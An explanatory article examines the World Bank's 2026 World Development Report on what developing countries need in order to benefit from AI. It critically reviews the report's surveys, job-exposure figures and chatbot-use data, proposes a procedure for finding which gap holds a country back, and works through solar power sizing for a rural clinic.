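# Electricity, connectivity, skills and institutions: what the World Bank's 2026 report says developing countries need in order to benefit from AI

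## What the World Bank says countries must do first

The World Development Report is the World Bank's annual flagship study of a single question in economic development. The 2026 edition, *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, is about what AI means for developing countries. The Bank classifies economies by national income per person as low, lower-middle, upper-middle or high income. "Developing countries" here means those in the first three groups.

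At the launch of its report on 4 August 2026, the World Bank (2026) said that AI could help developing countries achieve in a decade what would otherwise take a century, but only if their governments move fast to close gaps in power, connectivity, skills and institutional quality. Gaurav Nayyar, the report's director, said that "the window to get this right is narrow", and Indermit Gill, the Bank's chief economist, called AI a lifeline that developing economies should seize. Fitzgerald (2026) led with this narrow window in *World Bank warns developing countries have narrow window to embrace AI*, and Asharq Al-Awsat's *World Bank Calls on Developing Countries to Embrace AI for Better Governance* (2026) reported the warning that countries risked being left behind.

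In the foreword to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026), Gill applies the line about a decade and a century to services, meaning medical, legal, educational and farming advice reaching billions of people who now go without. Nayyar's team argues in the overview that training enough doctors, agronomists and capable officials can take generations, and that AI could make some of their expertise available much sooner. The claim is about spreading know-how, not about achieving a century's income growth in ten years, and the overview has no calculation to support it.

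Nayyar led the team of Bank staff behind the report (World Bank, 2026), with Susan Athey of Stanford and Ufuk Akcigit of the University of Chicago as academic leads and Gill among those giving overall guidance. The advisory panel included ministers from Morocco, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia, and Google's head of global affairs. The Bank lends for power lines, broadband and schools, so its advice to invest in them fits its own business. That is a reason to check the evidence, but not to dismiss it.

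The World Bank calls the report the first comprehensive assessment of AI's implications for developing countries, and much of what is new in it comes from two surveys. One covered about 4,200 firms in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, Thailand and the United States. The other went to government agencies in 129 economies, and agencies in 60 of them completed at least part of it. The firm survey leaves a large gap because it covered only formal firms with five or more employees, while more than half of workers in low- and lower-middle-income countries are self-employed.

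Sources differ on the number of people concerned. The figure is 6.8 billion in the August copy of the report and 5.6 billion on the World Bank's later document page for it. Nayyar also used 6.8 billion in a video, the UN's *World Bank / World Development Report* (2026). The argument does not depend on which figure is used, but anyone quoting one should say which text it comes from.

### Why AI needs other things around it

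Economists call a technology "general-purpose" when it spreads through the whole economy, keeps improving, and leads to further inventions in the industries that adopt it. Steam power, electricity and the internet are the usual examples. The World Bank classes AI as a general-purpose technology, using the concept that Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg set out in 1995. As evidence, it cites Avi Goldfarb, Bledi Taska and Florenta Teodoridis, who compared emerging technologies using online job postings and found that machine learning and related technologies fit the description.

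Technologies such as electricity and computers tend to bring small gains at first. In 1990, the economic historian Paul David described what happened when factories adopted electricity. Owners who merely replaced the steam engine with an electric motor kept the old layout, in which shafts and belts carried power from one source to all the machines. The large gains came after they redesigned the building so that each machine had its own motor and could be placed where the work required it. Firms that adopted computers likewise spent years changing workflows and management before productivity rose.

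A redesigned factory is an example of what economists call a complement, something a technology needs in order to be useful. The Bank divides AI's complements into analog ones (electricity, internet access, basic education, working institutions) and digital ones (computing power, machine-readable data, AI-related technical skills). Fixing one shortage may just reveal another. In the overview's example, a drug company that uses AI to find promising compounds faster may then run short of capacity for human trials.

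A 2026 study by Yan Liu and He Wang, which the World Bank cites, found that people used AI chatbots more intensively in countries with faster internet, better access to electricity, more schooling and stronger government, even after allowing for income per person. This gives some support to the idea that complements matter, but it is a correlation. Countries with dependable grids often have decent schools and competent ministries too, so the result does not show whether repairing the grid would raise AI use, or by how much.

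Institutions are one of the four gaps listed in the press release. But when Nayyar's team lists what governments should build so that small firms and farms can start using AI, it includes only electricity, broadband and literacy. The team discusses institutions mainly later, when it covers government as a buyer and regulator of AI.

### Capabilities, concentration and the three steps

Complements are one part of a three-part framework, along with capabilities (what AI can do) and concentration (how few companies and countries make it).

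The World Bank begins its discussion of capabilities with the shortage of professionals in poorer countries. Sub-Saharan Africa had 2.9 physicians for every 10,000 people in 2019, against a world average of 16.7. Primary schools have about 40 pupils per teacher in low-income countries, compared with about 15 in high-income countries. AI can now do some of the non-routine thinking that such professionals do. The World Bank expects it to help by lowering the expertise needed to enter an occupation, by moving tasks such as screening medical images from specialists to less specialised health workers, and by making people faster at the jobs they already have. But lower entry requirements also push wages down unless demand for the work grows, and the World Bank reports early signs that students are letting AI do some of the thinking they would otherwise have learned from.

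Five American companies expect to spend about $775 billion on AI infrastructure and other capital in 2026, more than Argentina's annual output. No low-income country can match that, and relying on a few foreign suppliers is risky. But a country that adopts existing technology avoids the cost of inventing it. The price of processing a million tokens (fragments of text) at the standard of the first ChatGPT model fell from about $20 in late 2022 to $0.07 two years later. The World Bank notes that this is the price of a fixed level of ability, and that the newest models cost more.

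The World Bank therefore sets out three steps. Adopting means using AI tools that already exist, which mostly requires the analog complements. Adapting means fitting those tools to local languages, laws and needs, for instance by connecting a chatbot to local documents or training an existing model further on local data. It also requires computing power, local-language data and people with technical skills. Advancing means building frontier AI, the most capable models of the day, and the infrastructure behind them. This requires similar resources to adapting, but on a vastly larger scale. The Bank advises countries to adopt, put most of their effort into adapting, and leave advancing for later or for the few countries that can afford it.

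The case for adapting AI tools rests on examples of tools that performed poorly in new settings. Researchers tested a British model for triaging suspected COVID-19 patients on data from Viet Nam, and its performance fell sharply because the patients were so different. An AI tool that screens for diabetic eye disease rejected more than 20 percent of the images that nurses took, because the clinics' lighting did not match the conditions in its training data. In Nigeria, a medical AI tool trained on data from high-income countries recommended far too many laboratory tests. These examples are good reasons not to import a tool untested, but they do not measure what a country gains by adapting one. The claim that adaptation will bring the biggest benefits is therefore the team's judgement. It is plausible, because SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages, sometimes does better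 in those languages than the largest global models.

"Advance" is the loosest of the three terms. The overview's examples include India's Sarvam AI and InkubaLM, a model for five African languages, because their makers trained models from scratch. That is an achievement, but it is different from building the world's most capable model, and a government need not expect to spend hundreds of billions of dollars to train a model for its own language.

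In its press release, the World Bank says that "None of this is possible without first investing in the basics." Gill writes in the foreword, however, that AI can help with narrow tasks even where electricity is unreliable and the internet "dodgy". This is possible through what the Bank calls small AI, tools built for a narrow task or for places where power, connections and devices are scarce. The two statements are compatible if the press release is about wide and productive use and Gill is describing particular tools that work in the meantime. The overview suggests this reading, since it describes some people benefiting now through voice calls on ordinary phones while broader adoption waits on power, connectivity and literacy. Still, a government that read only the press release would get too simple an idea of the order in which to spend.

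### Where the idea came from

The Bank has been making a version of this argument for ten years. *World Development Report 2016: Digital Dividends* found that phones and the internet had spread quickly but had benefited many developing countries less than they had hoped. It attributed this to a lack of "analog complements": regulation that keeps markets competitive, skills that match the new economy, and accountable institutions. The 2021 edition, *Data for Better Lives*, made a related point about data, much of whose value in developing countries remains untapped.

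The World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025: Strengthening AI Foundations* (November 2025) was the direct forerunner of the 2026 report. It introduced "four Cs" as the foundations for AI: connectivity (energy and digital infrastructure), compute (AI chips, data centres and cloud computing), context (data) and competency (skills). It called connectivity "the indispensable baseline". It already set out the steps "adopt, adapt, and innovate", and it urged countries to act before the gap grew wider. It found that AI use was rising in middle-income countries but remained very limited in low-income ones.

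The Bank's list has changed more across the three versions than its consistent vocabulary suggests. In 2016 "analog" meant regulation, skills and institutions. In 2026 it also covers physical infrastructure, namely electricity and internet access, which the earlier version treated separately. The 2025 list had no C for institutions, although the Bank promised to support institutional reform; by August 2026 institutional quality was one of four headline gaps. Electricity, which was part of "connectivity" in 2025, is now listed separately. The four gaps are a grouping that the Bank's economists chose and have revised. That doesn't make the current list wrong, but it has not been established that exactly four gaps matter.

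### The jobs at stake

The Bank tells developing countries to fear AI less than rich countries do, mainly because of its figures on jobs. There is more than one version of these figures.

| Share of existing jobs | Low- and middle-income countries | High-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| Open to automation by generative AI | 4.5% | 14.2% |
| Open to a productivity boost | 16.2% | 18.7% |
| Sum of the two | 20.7% | 32.9% |
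| At risk of automation, in Gill's foreword | under a tenth | over a third |

The International Labour Organization and the Polish research institute NASK scored the tasks in each occupation by how far generative AI (the kind that produces text, images, audio or code) could perform them, then sorted occupations into bands. The World Bank counts an occupation as exposed if it falls into any of the four exposure bands, which together include about a quarter of all occupations. It treats high exposure as a sign that AI is more likely to replace the worker, and medium exposure as a sign that AI is more likely to assist. It then uses the number of people in each occupation to calculate the share of jobs that are exposed. The published chart uses data from 137 countries.

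Estimates of how many jobs are exposed to AI depend a good deal on the cut-off. In a 2024 study, Mauro Cazzaniga and colleagues set it at the median occupation, so that half of all occupations counted as exposed, and found higher shares of exposed employment. Nayyar's team reports that its own index gives comparable results with that cut-off. Two very different estimates may therefore come from applying different cut-offs to the same pattern of exposure.

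Gill's foreword and the overview give different figures for the share of jobs at risk of automation. For developing countries, the foreword's "under a tenth" is consistent with the overview's 4.5 percent, though oddly loose. For high-income countries, its "over a third" is more than double the overview's 14.2 percent. Gill gives no method for the foreword's figures. They may include jobs that AI might assist, which would bring the high-income figure to 32.9 percent, close to a third, but the same sum for developing countries is 20.7 percent, twice the foreword's tenth. Both sets of figures put the risk of automation more than three times higher in high-income countries, and that comparison is safer to use than either set of levels. For the levels, the overview's numbers are better because they come with a definition.

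The index covers only generative AI. It leaves out predictive AI, which uses data to make forecasts or assign scores and is behind some of the report's best examples, such as weather forecasts for Indian farmers. The index also covers only tasks that exist today, and the team accepts that this may understate how much AI could assist workers. Finally, it describes what the technology could do, which is far more than an employer with an unreliable connection will pay for.

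The exposed jobs are a small share of the total but can still be important, because they cluster in information technology, finance and business services. These industries supply a growing part of middle-class employment in developing countries, and Nayyar's own book is about them as a route to growth. Studies that the World Bank cites found fewer job postings in China and India after generative AI arrived, with entry-level applicants hit hardest. By its own count, one large freelance platform sent 39 percent fewer jobs to developing countries in 2025. Other research found no measurable effect on outsourcing, or suggested that AI could increase it.

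Workers in poorer countries are less exposed to generative AI because so many of them do manual work, but the technology also has less to offer in that work. Nayyar said in the UN video that job disruption is less imminent in developing countries, but that the expected productivity gains are much higher in advanced economies. Nayyar added that "this adoption holds the key," referring to the wider and faster uptake of AI in advanced economies.

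## Finding which gap holds a country back

The World Bank names four gaps, and few poor countries can afford to close them all at once, so they have to choose where to start. Economists use the term "binding constraint", which here means the shortage whose removal would increase useful AI use the most. This is not always the widest gap. Handing out tablets in a district without a mobile signal will achieve little, even if hardly anyone there owns a tablet. The constraint can also differ within a country. A bank in Lagos, a rural clinic and a tax office may each go without AI for a different reason.

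One way to look for the gap that holds a country back is to compare places that have more of something, such as fast internet, with places that have less, and see where people use AI more. Another is to ask potential users what stops them. The World Bank's 2026 report draws on a comparison of chatbot use across countries, a survey of firms and a survey of governments. Electricity comes first on the Bank's list of gaps, but these three sources barely cover it.

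### Comparing countries

Liu and Wang (2025), in *Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?*, estimated the use of AI tools in each country from traffic to the tools' websites. (The figures here come from the March 2025 version; *World Development* published the paper in 2026.) They bought data for January 2022 to March 2024 from Semrush, a company that estimates website visits from browsing records and server logs and assigns each visit to a country by its internet address. As a check, they compared the traffic estimates with Google searches for "ChatGPT". When searches in a country were 10 percent higher, its estimated ChatGPT traffic was about 6 percent higher.

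They then looked for national characteristics that go with heavy use. For each quarter from the second of 2023 to the first of 2024, they took the number of ChatGPT visits per internet user and related it to one characteristic at a time:

log(visits per internet user) = α × characteristic + β × log(income per person) + quarter effect + error

Here α is the difference in use between countries that have the same income but differ in, say, literacy. Many of the characteristics are correlated, so Liu and Wang applied Lasso, a statistical method that discards predictors that add little. They put the remaining 11 into a single regression along with income. The table gives the results for six of them, with the coefficients converted into percentages.

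| Difference between countries | All ChatGPT visits | Visits from mobile devices | Visits from desktop computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed internet twice as fast | +39% | +125% | +29% |
| Mobile internet twice as fast | +23% | +64% | +38% |
| Share of people using 4G 10 points higher | +7% | +19% | +6% |
| Literacy rate 10 points higher | +17% | no clear link | +19% |
| English proficiency 0.1 higher (scale of 0 to 1) | +13% | +17% | +13% |
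| Share of people aged 20 to 34 1 point higher | +5% | no clear link | +7% |

Together, the 11 characteristics and income account for just over half of the variation in AI use. Income has no clear link to use once the regression includes the other characteristics. This might suggest that a government could raise AI use by improving networks and schools, even if the country stayed poor.

Liu and Wang do not claim this, and their method supports their caution. Where a country had no figure for one of the characteristics, they used a prediction based partly on the country's income, so some of the figures for literacy or internet speed partly reflect income. The regression's 670 observations cover only about 170 economies, each observed in four quarters, and several characteristics have the same value in all four. Liu, Huang and Wang (2025), in *Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?*, an update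 under the same main title, found that income per person strongly predicted growth in adoption.

It is also a little odd that, in the table, faster fixed internet goes with far more visits from mobile devices than from desktop computers. People using their phones on home Wi-Fi could explain this, but fixed speed may also stand in for something broader, such as how modern a country's cities are.

A comparison with web search supports the same conclusion. A literacy rate 10 percentage points higher is associated with about 18 percent more visits to chatbots and 24 percent more to search engines. The share of people using 4G is also tied more closely to search than to chatbots. So a good part of what Liu and Wang measured is what makes people use the web at all. Mobile internet speed and the share of young adults are more specific to AI, since both have a clear link to chatbot use and none to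 search.

For the poorest countries, the biggest difficulty is that the measure is visits *per internet user*. If half of a country's people are online, and new power lines and phone masts connect the other half, who use ChatGPT just as often, total use doubles but visits per internet user do not change. The regression can help explain why some people who are online use AI more than others, but it is a poor guide to what keeps people offline, which is where electricity and network coverage matter most.

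The 11 characteristics in the final regression do not include electricity or any measure of government quality. The World Bank cites Liu and Wang for links with both, but those links have no effect size to compare with the ones in the table. The Bank also dates the links to 2025, but according to the blog post *Who on earth has been using generative AI?* (2026), the traffic data in the published article end in March 2024.

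The data also leave out people who use an AI model through another company's app, such as a farmer who gets advice from a chatbot inside WhatsApp. The Bank recommends exactly this kind of use where infrastructure is weak.

Governments can also learn from countries that don't fit the pattern. In March 2024 the Philippines had 1.18 ChatGPT visits per internet user, about seven times the median for lower-middle-income economies. Liu and Wang attribute this to its large information technology and outsourcing industries, where many people do work that a chatbot can help with. In a country where most people farm or trade in markets, low use might have less to do with any of the four gaps than with how little today's chatbots can help with that work.

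Liu and Wang conclude that catching up depends on better digital infrastructure, more support for local languages and stronger basic skills. *Who on earth has been using generative AI?* comments that this sounds like a general prescription for development policy. That criticism is fair if the aim is to choose among these three.

### Asking firms

The World Bank's 2026 survey covered 3,813 firms in developing countries: 1,355 in India, 777 in Nigeria, 603 in Mexico, 360 each in Kenya and Thailand, and 358 in Jordan. It also covered 392 in the United States. Elwyn Davies and five colleagues wrote up the results in *Adopting Fast and Slow*, a background paper for the report. The published averages give each developing country equal weight, so Jordan's 358 firms count for as much as India's 1,355.

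Firms that did not use AI gave their main reason, and firms that did use it named the main thing stopping them from using it more. Each could choose only one answer. The published answers are:

- lack of knowledge
- too expensive
- concerns about privacy or security
- lack of skilled workers
- lack of data
- laws and regulations
- disappointing results from earlier use

In the developing countries, expense and lack of knowledge were the most common answers among both users and non-users. The World Bank's chart of the answers stops at 30 percent, so at most 30 percent of firms chose any one answer.

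The survey's published list of answers does not include electricity or internet access. This is a serious omission, because about three-quarters of firms in Sub-Saharan Africa report power outages. Unless the questionnaire offered more answers than the Bank published, a Nigerian workshop that loses power every afternoon had to choose something else, so the survey cannot show that firms care more about information than about power.

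There is some reason to think that most of these firms already have basic access. The World Bank also asked whether they used messaging apps, had a website or social media page, and used standard office software. Between 71 and 91 percent said yes, depending on the technology and the size of the firm. About a fifth of the small firms in the six developing countries had adopted AI chatbots, compared with a quarter in the United States. If poor infrastructure were holding such firms back, the difference would probably be wider.

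The World Bank summarises the answer "too expensive" as a lack of finance, but firms can mean different things by it. A firm that cannot borrow has a different problem from one that has the money but doubts that a subscription is worth it. Others may be thinking of the price of mobile data or new computers, in which case their problem is connectivity. Some firms cannot get the foreign currency or credit card they need to pay a foreign supplier. Cheaper loans would help firms that cannot borrow but do little for the rest. A government repeating the survey should ask firms what exactly is too expensive.

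The answer "lack of knowledge" has better support, because researchers have tried supplying the knowledge. The World Bank cites a field experiment with more than 500 start-ups around the world, in which entrepreneurs who learned how other businesses had used AI found more ways to use it in their own. In Czechia, programmes that showed firms how various AI tools work raised adoption within those firms by 26 percent. These results are stronger evidence than a survey answer because they show what happened when the supposed obstacle was reduced. But start-ups and Czech companies are more likely than a typical business in a poor country to have dependable power and internet, so the same training might achieve less there.

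The survey included no low-income countries. It covered only manufacturing, construction and services, leaving out farms, the self-employed and the smallest businesses. In low- and lower-middle-income countries, nearly 90 percent of workers are in firms with fewer than ten people. In Malawi or Niger, firms like those surveyed make up a small and unusually well-equipped part of the economy.

### Asking governments

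In the World Bank's survey of governments, the AI and Data for Better Governance Survey, the national digital agency or its equivalent answered the core questions in 57 economies: 12 low-income, 12 lower-middle-income, 16 upper-middle-income and 17 high-income. The low-income group includes Burundi, Malawi, South Sudan and Yemen, so this survey covers countries that the firm survey does not. *Reproducibility package for World Development Report 2026* (Nayyar, Siddharth and colleagues, 2026) gives slightly different totals for the data file behind the charts: 65 responses from 58 countries.

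The World Bank asked officials how much various obstacles limited their government's use of AI, with separate questions for services that deal directly with the public and for internal work. It counted the obstacles they rated major or moderate. For services to the public, the main obstacles were the limited skills of citizens and frontline staff, poor connectivity, and AI tools that do not support local languages. The Bank reports that these obstacles were greatest in low- and lower-middle-income economies. For internal work, the most common obstacle was the quality and availability of data. Officials could also cite tight budgets, a shortage of people able to build AI systems, and old computer systems that do not work together.

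A ministry's head office usually has power, computers and an internet connection, while a village school may have none of them. But the head office often lacks usable records, because its information is spread across PDF files, legal documents, old databases and the memories of long-serving staff.

So the gap that holds a ministry back can depend on how it wants to use AI. If an education ministry wants to predict which pupils are likely to drop out, it needs complete digital attendance records. If it wants to give rural teachers an assistant for planning lessons, the teachers need phones, a signal and some training. The World Bank cites early evidence from Sierra Leone that teachers were more likely to use AI tools, even through a familiar app such as WhatsApp, after someone showed them how to fit the tools into their work.

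The survey has limits for diagnosis because the Bank's charts combine 24 low- and lower-middle-income economies into one group. A single government's answer moves the group's result by about four percentage points. The group also includes both Egypt and low-income South Sudan, although less than half of the population of low-income countries has electricity. The average may therefore not describe a country at either end of the group.

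The respondents are also officials in a digital agency, reporting on the difficulties of nurses, teachers and citizens. They may know the agency's own problems much better, and they may find it easier to name the public's lack of skills as an obstacle than their own department's resistance to change. Unlike the firms, which each chose a single obstacle, the officials could rate every obstacle as major, so their answers do not rank obstacles as the firms' answers do.

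The published list for frontline services also has no separate entry for electricity, though some officials may have taken "connectivity or digital access" to include it. In both surveys, then, respondents could not single out electricity as the obstacle. The Bank may still be right to put electricity first, because a phone or a router cannot run without power. But a government cannot learn from these surveys how often electricity, rather than something else, is the obstacle, so it has to do its own count.

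### Counting schools that have everything they need

Rural schools in Sub-Saharan Africa show how such a count would work. According to the World Bank, 32 percent of them lack regular electricity and 68 percent lack consistent internet access. Teachers who rely on their school for electricity and internet access need both to use an online tool, but the two figures do not show how many schools have both.

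No more than 32 percent of schools can have both electricity and internet, because only 32 percent have internet. If schools with and without electricity were equally likely to have internet, the share with both would be 0.68 × 0.32, or about 22 percent. The true figure is probably closer to 32 percent, since a school without power will struggle to keep a connection running. The table shows both cases.

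| Rural schools with | If every school with internet also has power | If power and internet are unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Power and internet | 32% | 22% |
| Power only | 36% | 46% |
| Internet only | 0% | 10% |
| Neither | 32% | 22% |

If a government could supply only one of the two, internet access would leave more schools with both. It would do so for the 36 or 46 percent of schools that have power but no internet, while electricity would do so for none or 10 percent. The difference is 36 percentage points whatever the overlap, because 68 percent of schools have electricity and 32 percent have internet. For online tools in these schools, internet access is therefore missing more often, even though electricity is the more basic need. Schools with neither need both, and an internet connection would be of little use to them until they had power.

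Which gap holds a country back depends on the tool and who uses it. An application that runs offline on a phone needs only a charged battery, so 68 percent of the schools could use it straight away, and the rest would first need electricity. If pupils are to use the tool themselves, their reading ability matters too. The World Bank reports that 89 percent of 10-year-olds in the region cannot read and understand a simple text, so a written chatbot would be of little use to most of them, whatever equipment their school had. Pupils' reading ability would not limit the use of an assistant for teachers.

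The count also leaves out cost. Connecting a school that already has power may be cheap if the school is near a mobile mast and very expensive if it is not. The count does not account for whether teachers would use the tool once they could, either, and the evidence from Sierra Leone gives some reason to doubt that they would without guidance.

The school figures are probably older than the World Bank's overview suggests. It gives them "as of 2024", but its note cites a UNESCO publication from 2023, which cannot contain data for 2024. Elsewhere, the overview rounds the same figures and cites a World Bank publication, also from 2023. The overview dates the reading figure to 2024, but a later chapter dates it to 2022.

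The wording also varies. The overview uses "regular" for electricity and "consistent" for internet access, while the report's press release, the World Bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026), uses "reliable" and "dependable". Without a definition, it is unclear whether a school with three hours of power a day counts as having electricity. The figures are good enough to illustrate the method and show that the shortage is large, but an education ministry making decisions about real schools needs its own records of power and internet access at each school.

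### What a readiness score leaves out

Several organisations rank countries by how ready they are for AI. The International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index combines indicators of digital infrastructure, human capital and labour market policy, innovation and economic integration, and regulation and ethics. Oxford Insights, a consultancy, ranks 193 economies on how ready their governments are to use AI in their operations. Liu and Wang object that most such reports and indexes focus on the supply of AI, give developing countries limited coverage and often include little on generative AI.

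Averaging is a more basic problem for diagnosis, and it would remain even if the data were perfect. When an index averages its parts, a high score on one makes up for a low score on another. Complements don't work that way, because a fast connection cannot make up for a lack of power. For example, the rural schools would score 68 out of 100 for electricity and 32 for internet, an average of 50, yet at most 32 percent of them have both.

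Two countries with the same average may also need quite different things. A country that scores 50 on each of electricity, internet, skills and institutions has the same average as one that scores 20 on electricity and 60 on each of the others, but only the second has an obvious place to start looking. A national score also combines the capital with the countryside, and private firms with public clinics, although the surveys suggest that their obstacles differ.

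An index's component scores are more useful than its total because they can show where a country lags behind others with similar incomes. But a low score is only a reason to investigate. A country may score poorly on AI regulation, for instance, yet passing a law may have no effect on whether its clinics use AI.

### A short diagnostic procedure

A government could carry out the following steps with information that it mostly already has or could collect in a few months.

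1. Choose a particular use and a particular group of users, such as a lesson-planning assistant for rural primary teachers. "AI in education" is too broad to diagnose.
2. List what that use requires at each site. For the teachers, this might be a charged phone, a mobile signal, affordable data, a tool in a language they read, and an hour or two of training.
3. Count the sites that have everything, the sites that lack exactly one thing, and the sites that lack several. This requires records for each school or clinic, because national averages do not show which shortages occur together.
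4. Visit sites that have everything and still do not use the tool. If there are many, the problem may be that people do not know about it, do not trust it or do not find it useful, and more equipment will not solve that.
5. Ask users and non-users what stops them. Put electricity and internet access on the list of answers, and leave room for answers that nobody expected.
6. Supply the item that seems to be missing at a random selection of sites, and compare use there with use at the others after a few months. If it hardly differs, go back to step 3 before paying for a national programme.
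7. Repeat the count after each large investment, since schools that have just received power may turn out to need a signal next.

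## Supplying reliable electricity

If a count finds that a clinic or school has no electricity, or too little, the next step is to work out how much it needs and for how many hours a day. The amount can be small. When a nurse asks a chatbot a question, the heavy computing happens in a distant data centre, so the clinic has to power only the phone or laptop and the equipment that connects it to the internet.

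### A connection and a supply that stays on

Power is measured in watts (W) and energy in watt-hours (Wh), so a 10 W bulb uses 10 Wh in an hour. Energy agencies grade household supplies from Tier 0, which is almost nothing, to Tier 5. *Tracking SDG7* (2026), an analysis by Sustainable Energy for All (SEforALL), lists the minimum for each tier. The last column of the table below is a rough guide based on the device figures in the later clinic example.

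| Tier | Hours a day | Power | Energy a day | What the minimum could run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 W | 12 Wh | about half of one smartphone charge |
| 2 | 4 | 50 W | 200 Wh | four phones and about three hours on a laptop |
| 3 | 8 | 200 W | 1,000 Wh | phones, a laptop and a small satellite terminal |
| 4 | 16 | 800 W | 3,425 Wh | the same with a large terminal, and some to spare |
| 5 | 23 | 2,000 W | 8,219 Wh | a small office, almost without interruption |

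Official statistics count a household as having electricity once it reaches Tier 1, even though a household at the bottom of that tier cannot fully charge one smartphone a day. SEforALL acknowledges that the official tracking measures connection, not consumption.

Phones and laptops can run on their batteries through an outage of a few hours, but a router or satellite terminal usually has no battery. When it loses power, AI tools that rely on a data centre stop working. A clinic with power for most of the day may need only a modest battery for its internet equipment, while one with four hours of power a day needs enough battery storage to run nearly all its equipment.

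### Who has electricity, and how often it fails

In 2024, the year of the latest official figures, about 92 percent of the world's people had electricity and 655 million did not. Of those without it, 563 million lived in Sub-Saharan Africa. These figures come from *Access to Electricity*, a chapter by ESMAP, the World Bank's energy assistance programme, in the annual report in which five international agencies track the UN's energy goal. According to SEforALL, 83 percent of people in Sub-Saharan Africa's towns and cities have electricity, compared with only 33 percent in the countryside.

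The World Bank's 2026 report finds that nearly everyone in middle- and high-income countries had electricity in 2023, compared with less than half of people in low-income countries. Nigeria, a lower-middle-income country, is a large exception, with 87 million people without electricity, the most of any country. The Democratic Republic of Congo has 85 million and Ethiopia 57 million. In South Sudan, only about one person in twenty has electricity.

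The share of the world's population with access to electricity rose by 0.70 percentage points a year between 2010 and 2020, but by half that between 2020 and 2024. ESMAP calculates that reaching everyone by 2030 would take 1.35 points a year. Population growth is a large part of the difficulty. According to SEforALL's *Universal Electricity Access by 2030*, Africa has connected 453 million people since 2010, but its population grew by 443 million, so the number without electricity fell by only 10 million.

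There is much less data on reliability. In the World Bank's report, about half of firms in South Asia and in Latin America and the Caribbean report outages, compared with three-quarters in Sub-Saharan Africa. These figures count a firm that has occasional short outages the same as one that loses power every afternoon, so they are little help in choosing a battery. According to ESMAP, about 35 percent of solar customers use their panels as a backup to the grid, which hints at how much people value a steadier supply.

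### What a small clinic needs

A clinic might have one satellite terminal, one laptop and four phones, and open eight hours a day. SpaceX lists average power use of 75 to 100 W for its standard Starlink terminal and 25 to 40 W for the smaller Mini. A laptop in ordinary office use draws perhaps 15 to 30 W, well below the 45 or 65 W printed on many chargers. A common 5,000 milliamp-hour phone battery stores about 19 Wh, but charging it takes about 25 Wh because some energy is lost as heat. The table uses the higher end of each range.

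| Equipment | Power | Time | Energy a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard satellite terminal | 100 W | 8 hours | 800 Wh |
| Laptop | 30 W | 8 hours | 240 Wh |
| Four phones | – | one full charge each | 100 Wh |
| Total | | | 1,140 Wh |

This is slightly more than the Tier 3 minimum and 95 times the Tier 1 minimum.

To size the solar panel, divide the daily energy by the hours of full sun and by the share of the panel's output that reaches the equipment. "Hours of full sun" converts a whole day of weak and strong sunlight into the equivalent number of hours at the panel's rated output. Assume 4.5 hours, a cautious figure for much of Africa, and losses of 30 percent from heat, dust and wiring:

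panel = 1,140 ÷ (4.5 × 0.7) ≈ 360 W

The battery should carry the clinic through a day without sun. Assume that the clinic uses only 80 percent of a lithium battery's capacity, to make it last longer, and loses 10 percent of the energy on the way out:

battery = 1,140 ÷ (0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 1,600 Wh

A 360 W panel would only just meet the daily load and leave nothing to recharge the battery after a cloudy day. With a 500 W panel, the clinic would have about 435 Wh a day to spare and could replace the lost charge in under three days.

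The choice of internet connection changes the result more than anything else does.

| Connection | Energy a day | Panel | Battery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard terminal, on day and night | 2,740 Wh | 870 W | 3,800 Wh |
| Standard terminal, 8 hours | 1,140 Wh | 360 W | 1,600 Wh |
| Mini terminal, 8 hours | 660 Wh | 210 W | 920 Wh |
| Mobile signal through a phone | 340 Wh | 110 W | 470 Wh |

A clinic with a good mobile signal needs less than a third of the energy of one that relies on the standard satellite terminal. Switching the terminal off at night more than halves the size of the power system required. Planners should therefore know how a site will get online before ordering solar panels. These comparisons exclude lights, medical equipment and a vaccine fridge, which need additional power. The fridge is best on its own supply, so that a laptop left running can't drain its power and spoil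 the vaccines.

### Grid, mini-grid or stand-alone solar

Extending the grid suits places that are close to an existing line and will use a lot of power. The poles, wires and transformers cost about the same however much electricity customers use. As ESMAP explains, heavy users eventually pay for their connection through their bills, while light users may need a subsidy every year. A grain mill or welding workshop near a line is therefore a much better candidate than a remote clinic with one laptop. Where the grid already reaches a site, connecting to it is usually the obvious choice, with a battery to cover outages.

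A mini-grid is a small local power station, often solar with batteries, and the wires that carry its electricity to a village or market. It suits a cluster of homes, shops and public buildings far from the main grid, especially if some of them use power during the day. ESMAP estimates that, as of 2022, more than 21,500 mini-grids provided nearly 48 million people with Tier 4 service or better. ESMAP's handbook *Mini Grids for Half a Billion People* (2022) put the cost of electricity from the best solar mini-grids at about $0.38 per kilowatt-hour (1,000 Wh), so the clinic's 1,140 Wh would cost about 43 cents a day. Customers may pay more or less than this, since public money currently has to cover about 60 percent of the cost of connections.

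Stand-alone solar, a panel and battery for one building, best suits scattered sites with small loads. It doesn't depend on power lines or nearby customers, but the owner has to maintain it. ESMAP reports that it would cost $21 billion, or about $53 each, to supply the 398 million people for whom off-grid solar is the cheapest option. This covers household systems, which typically provide Tier 1 or Tier 2 service at best. Equipping a clinic would cost more.

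For comparison, SEforALL estimates that achieving universal access would mean connecting 177 million people a year at an annual cost of about $30 billion, or roughly $170 per person across all three methods. These figures are planners' averages, and the cost at a particular site depends on its distance from a line, the number of nearby customers and the price of transport and repairs. A ministry therefore needs local quotes that include replacement batteries, because leaving them out makes stand-alone solar look cheaper than it is.

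ESMAP reports that only 22 percent of households without electricity could afford the monthly payments on a Tier 1 solar home system, the cheapest option. Investment in off-grid solar is also too low, at about $300 million in 2024, when the sector needed $3.5 billion a year.

### Mission 300

The World Bank presents Mission 300 as its main answer to the power gap and as a foundation for wider use of AI. The World Bank and the African Development Bank launched it in April 2024 to bring electricity to 300 million people in Sub-Saharan Africa by the end of 2030. The World Bank is responsible for 250 million people and the African Development Bank for 50 million. The Rockefeller Foundation, SEforALL and the Global Energy Alliance for People and Planet support the work, and 36 governments have adopted "energy compacts", which are national plans for investment and reform.

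According to the World Bank's *FAQ* on the programme, lenders and donors had pledged more than $50 billion by July 2026. Commitments were much lower. The World Bank had committed $10.4 billion and the African Development Bank had approved $9 billion, both including money from co-financiers.

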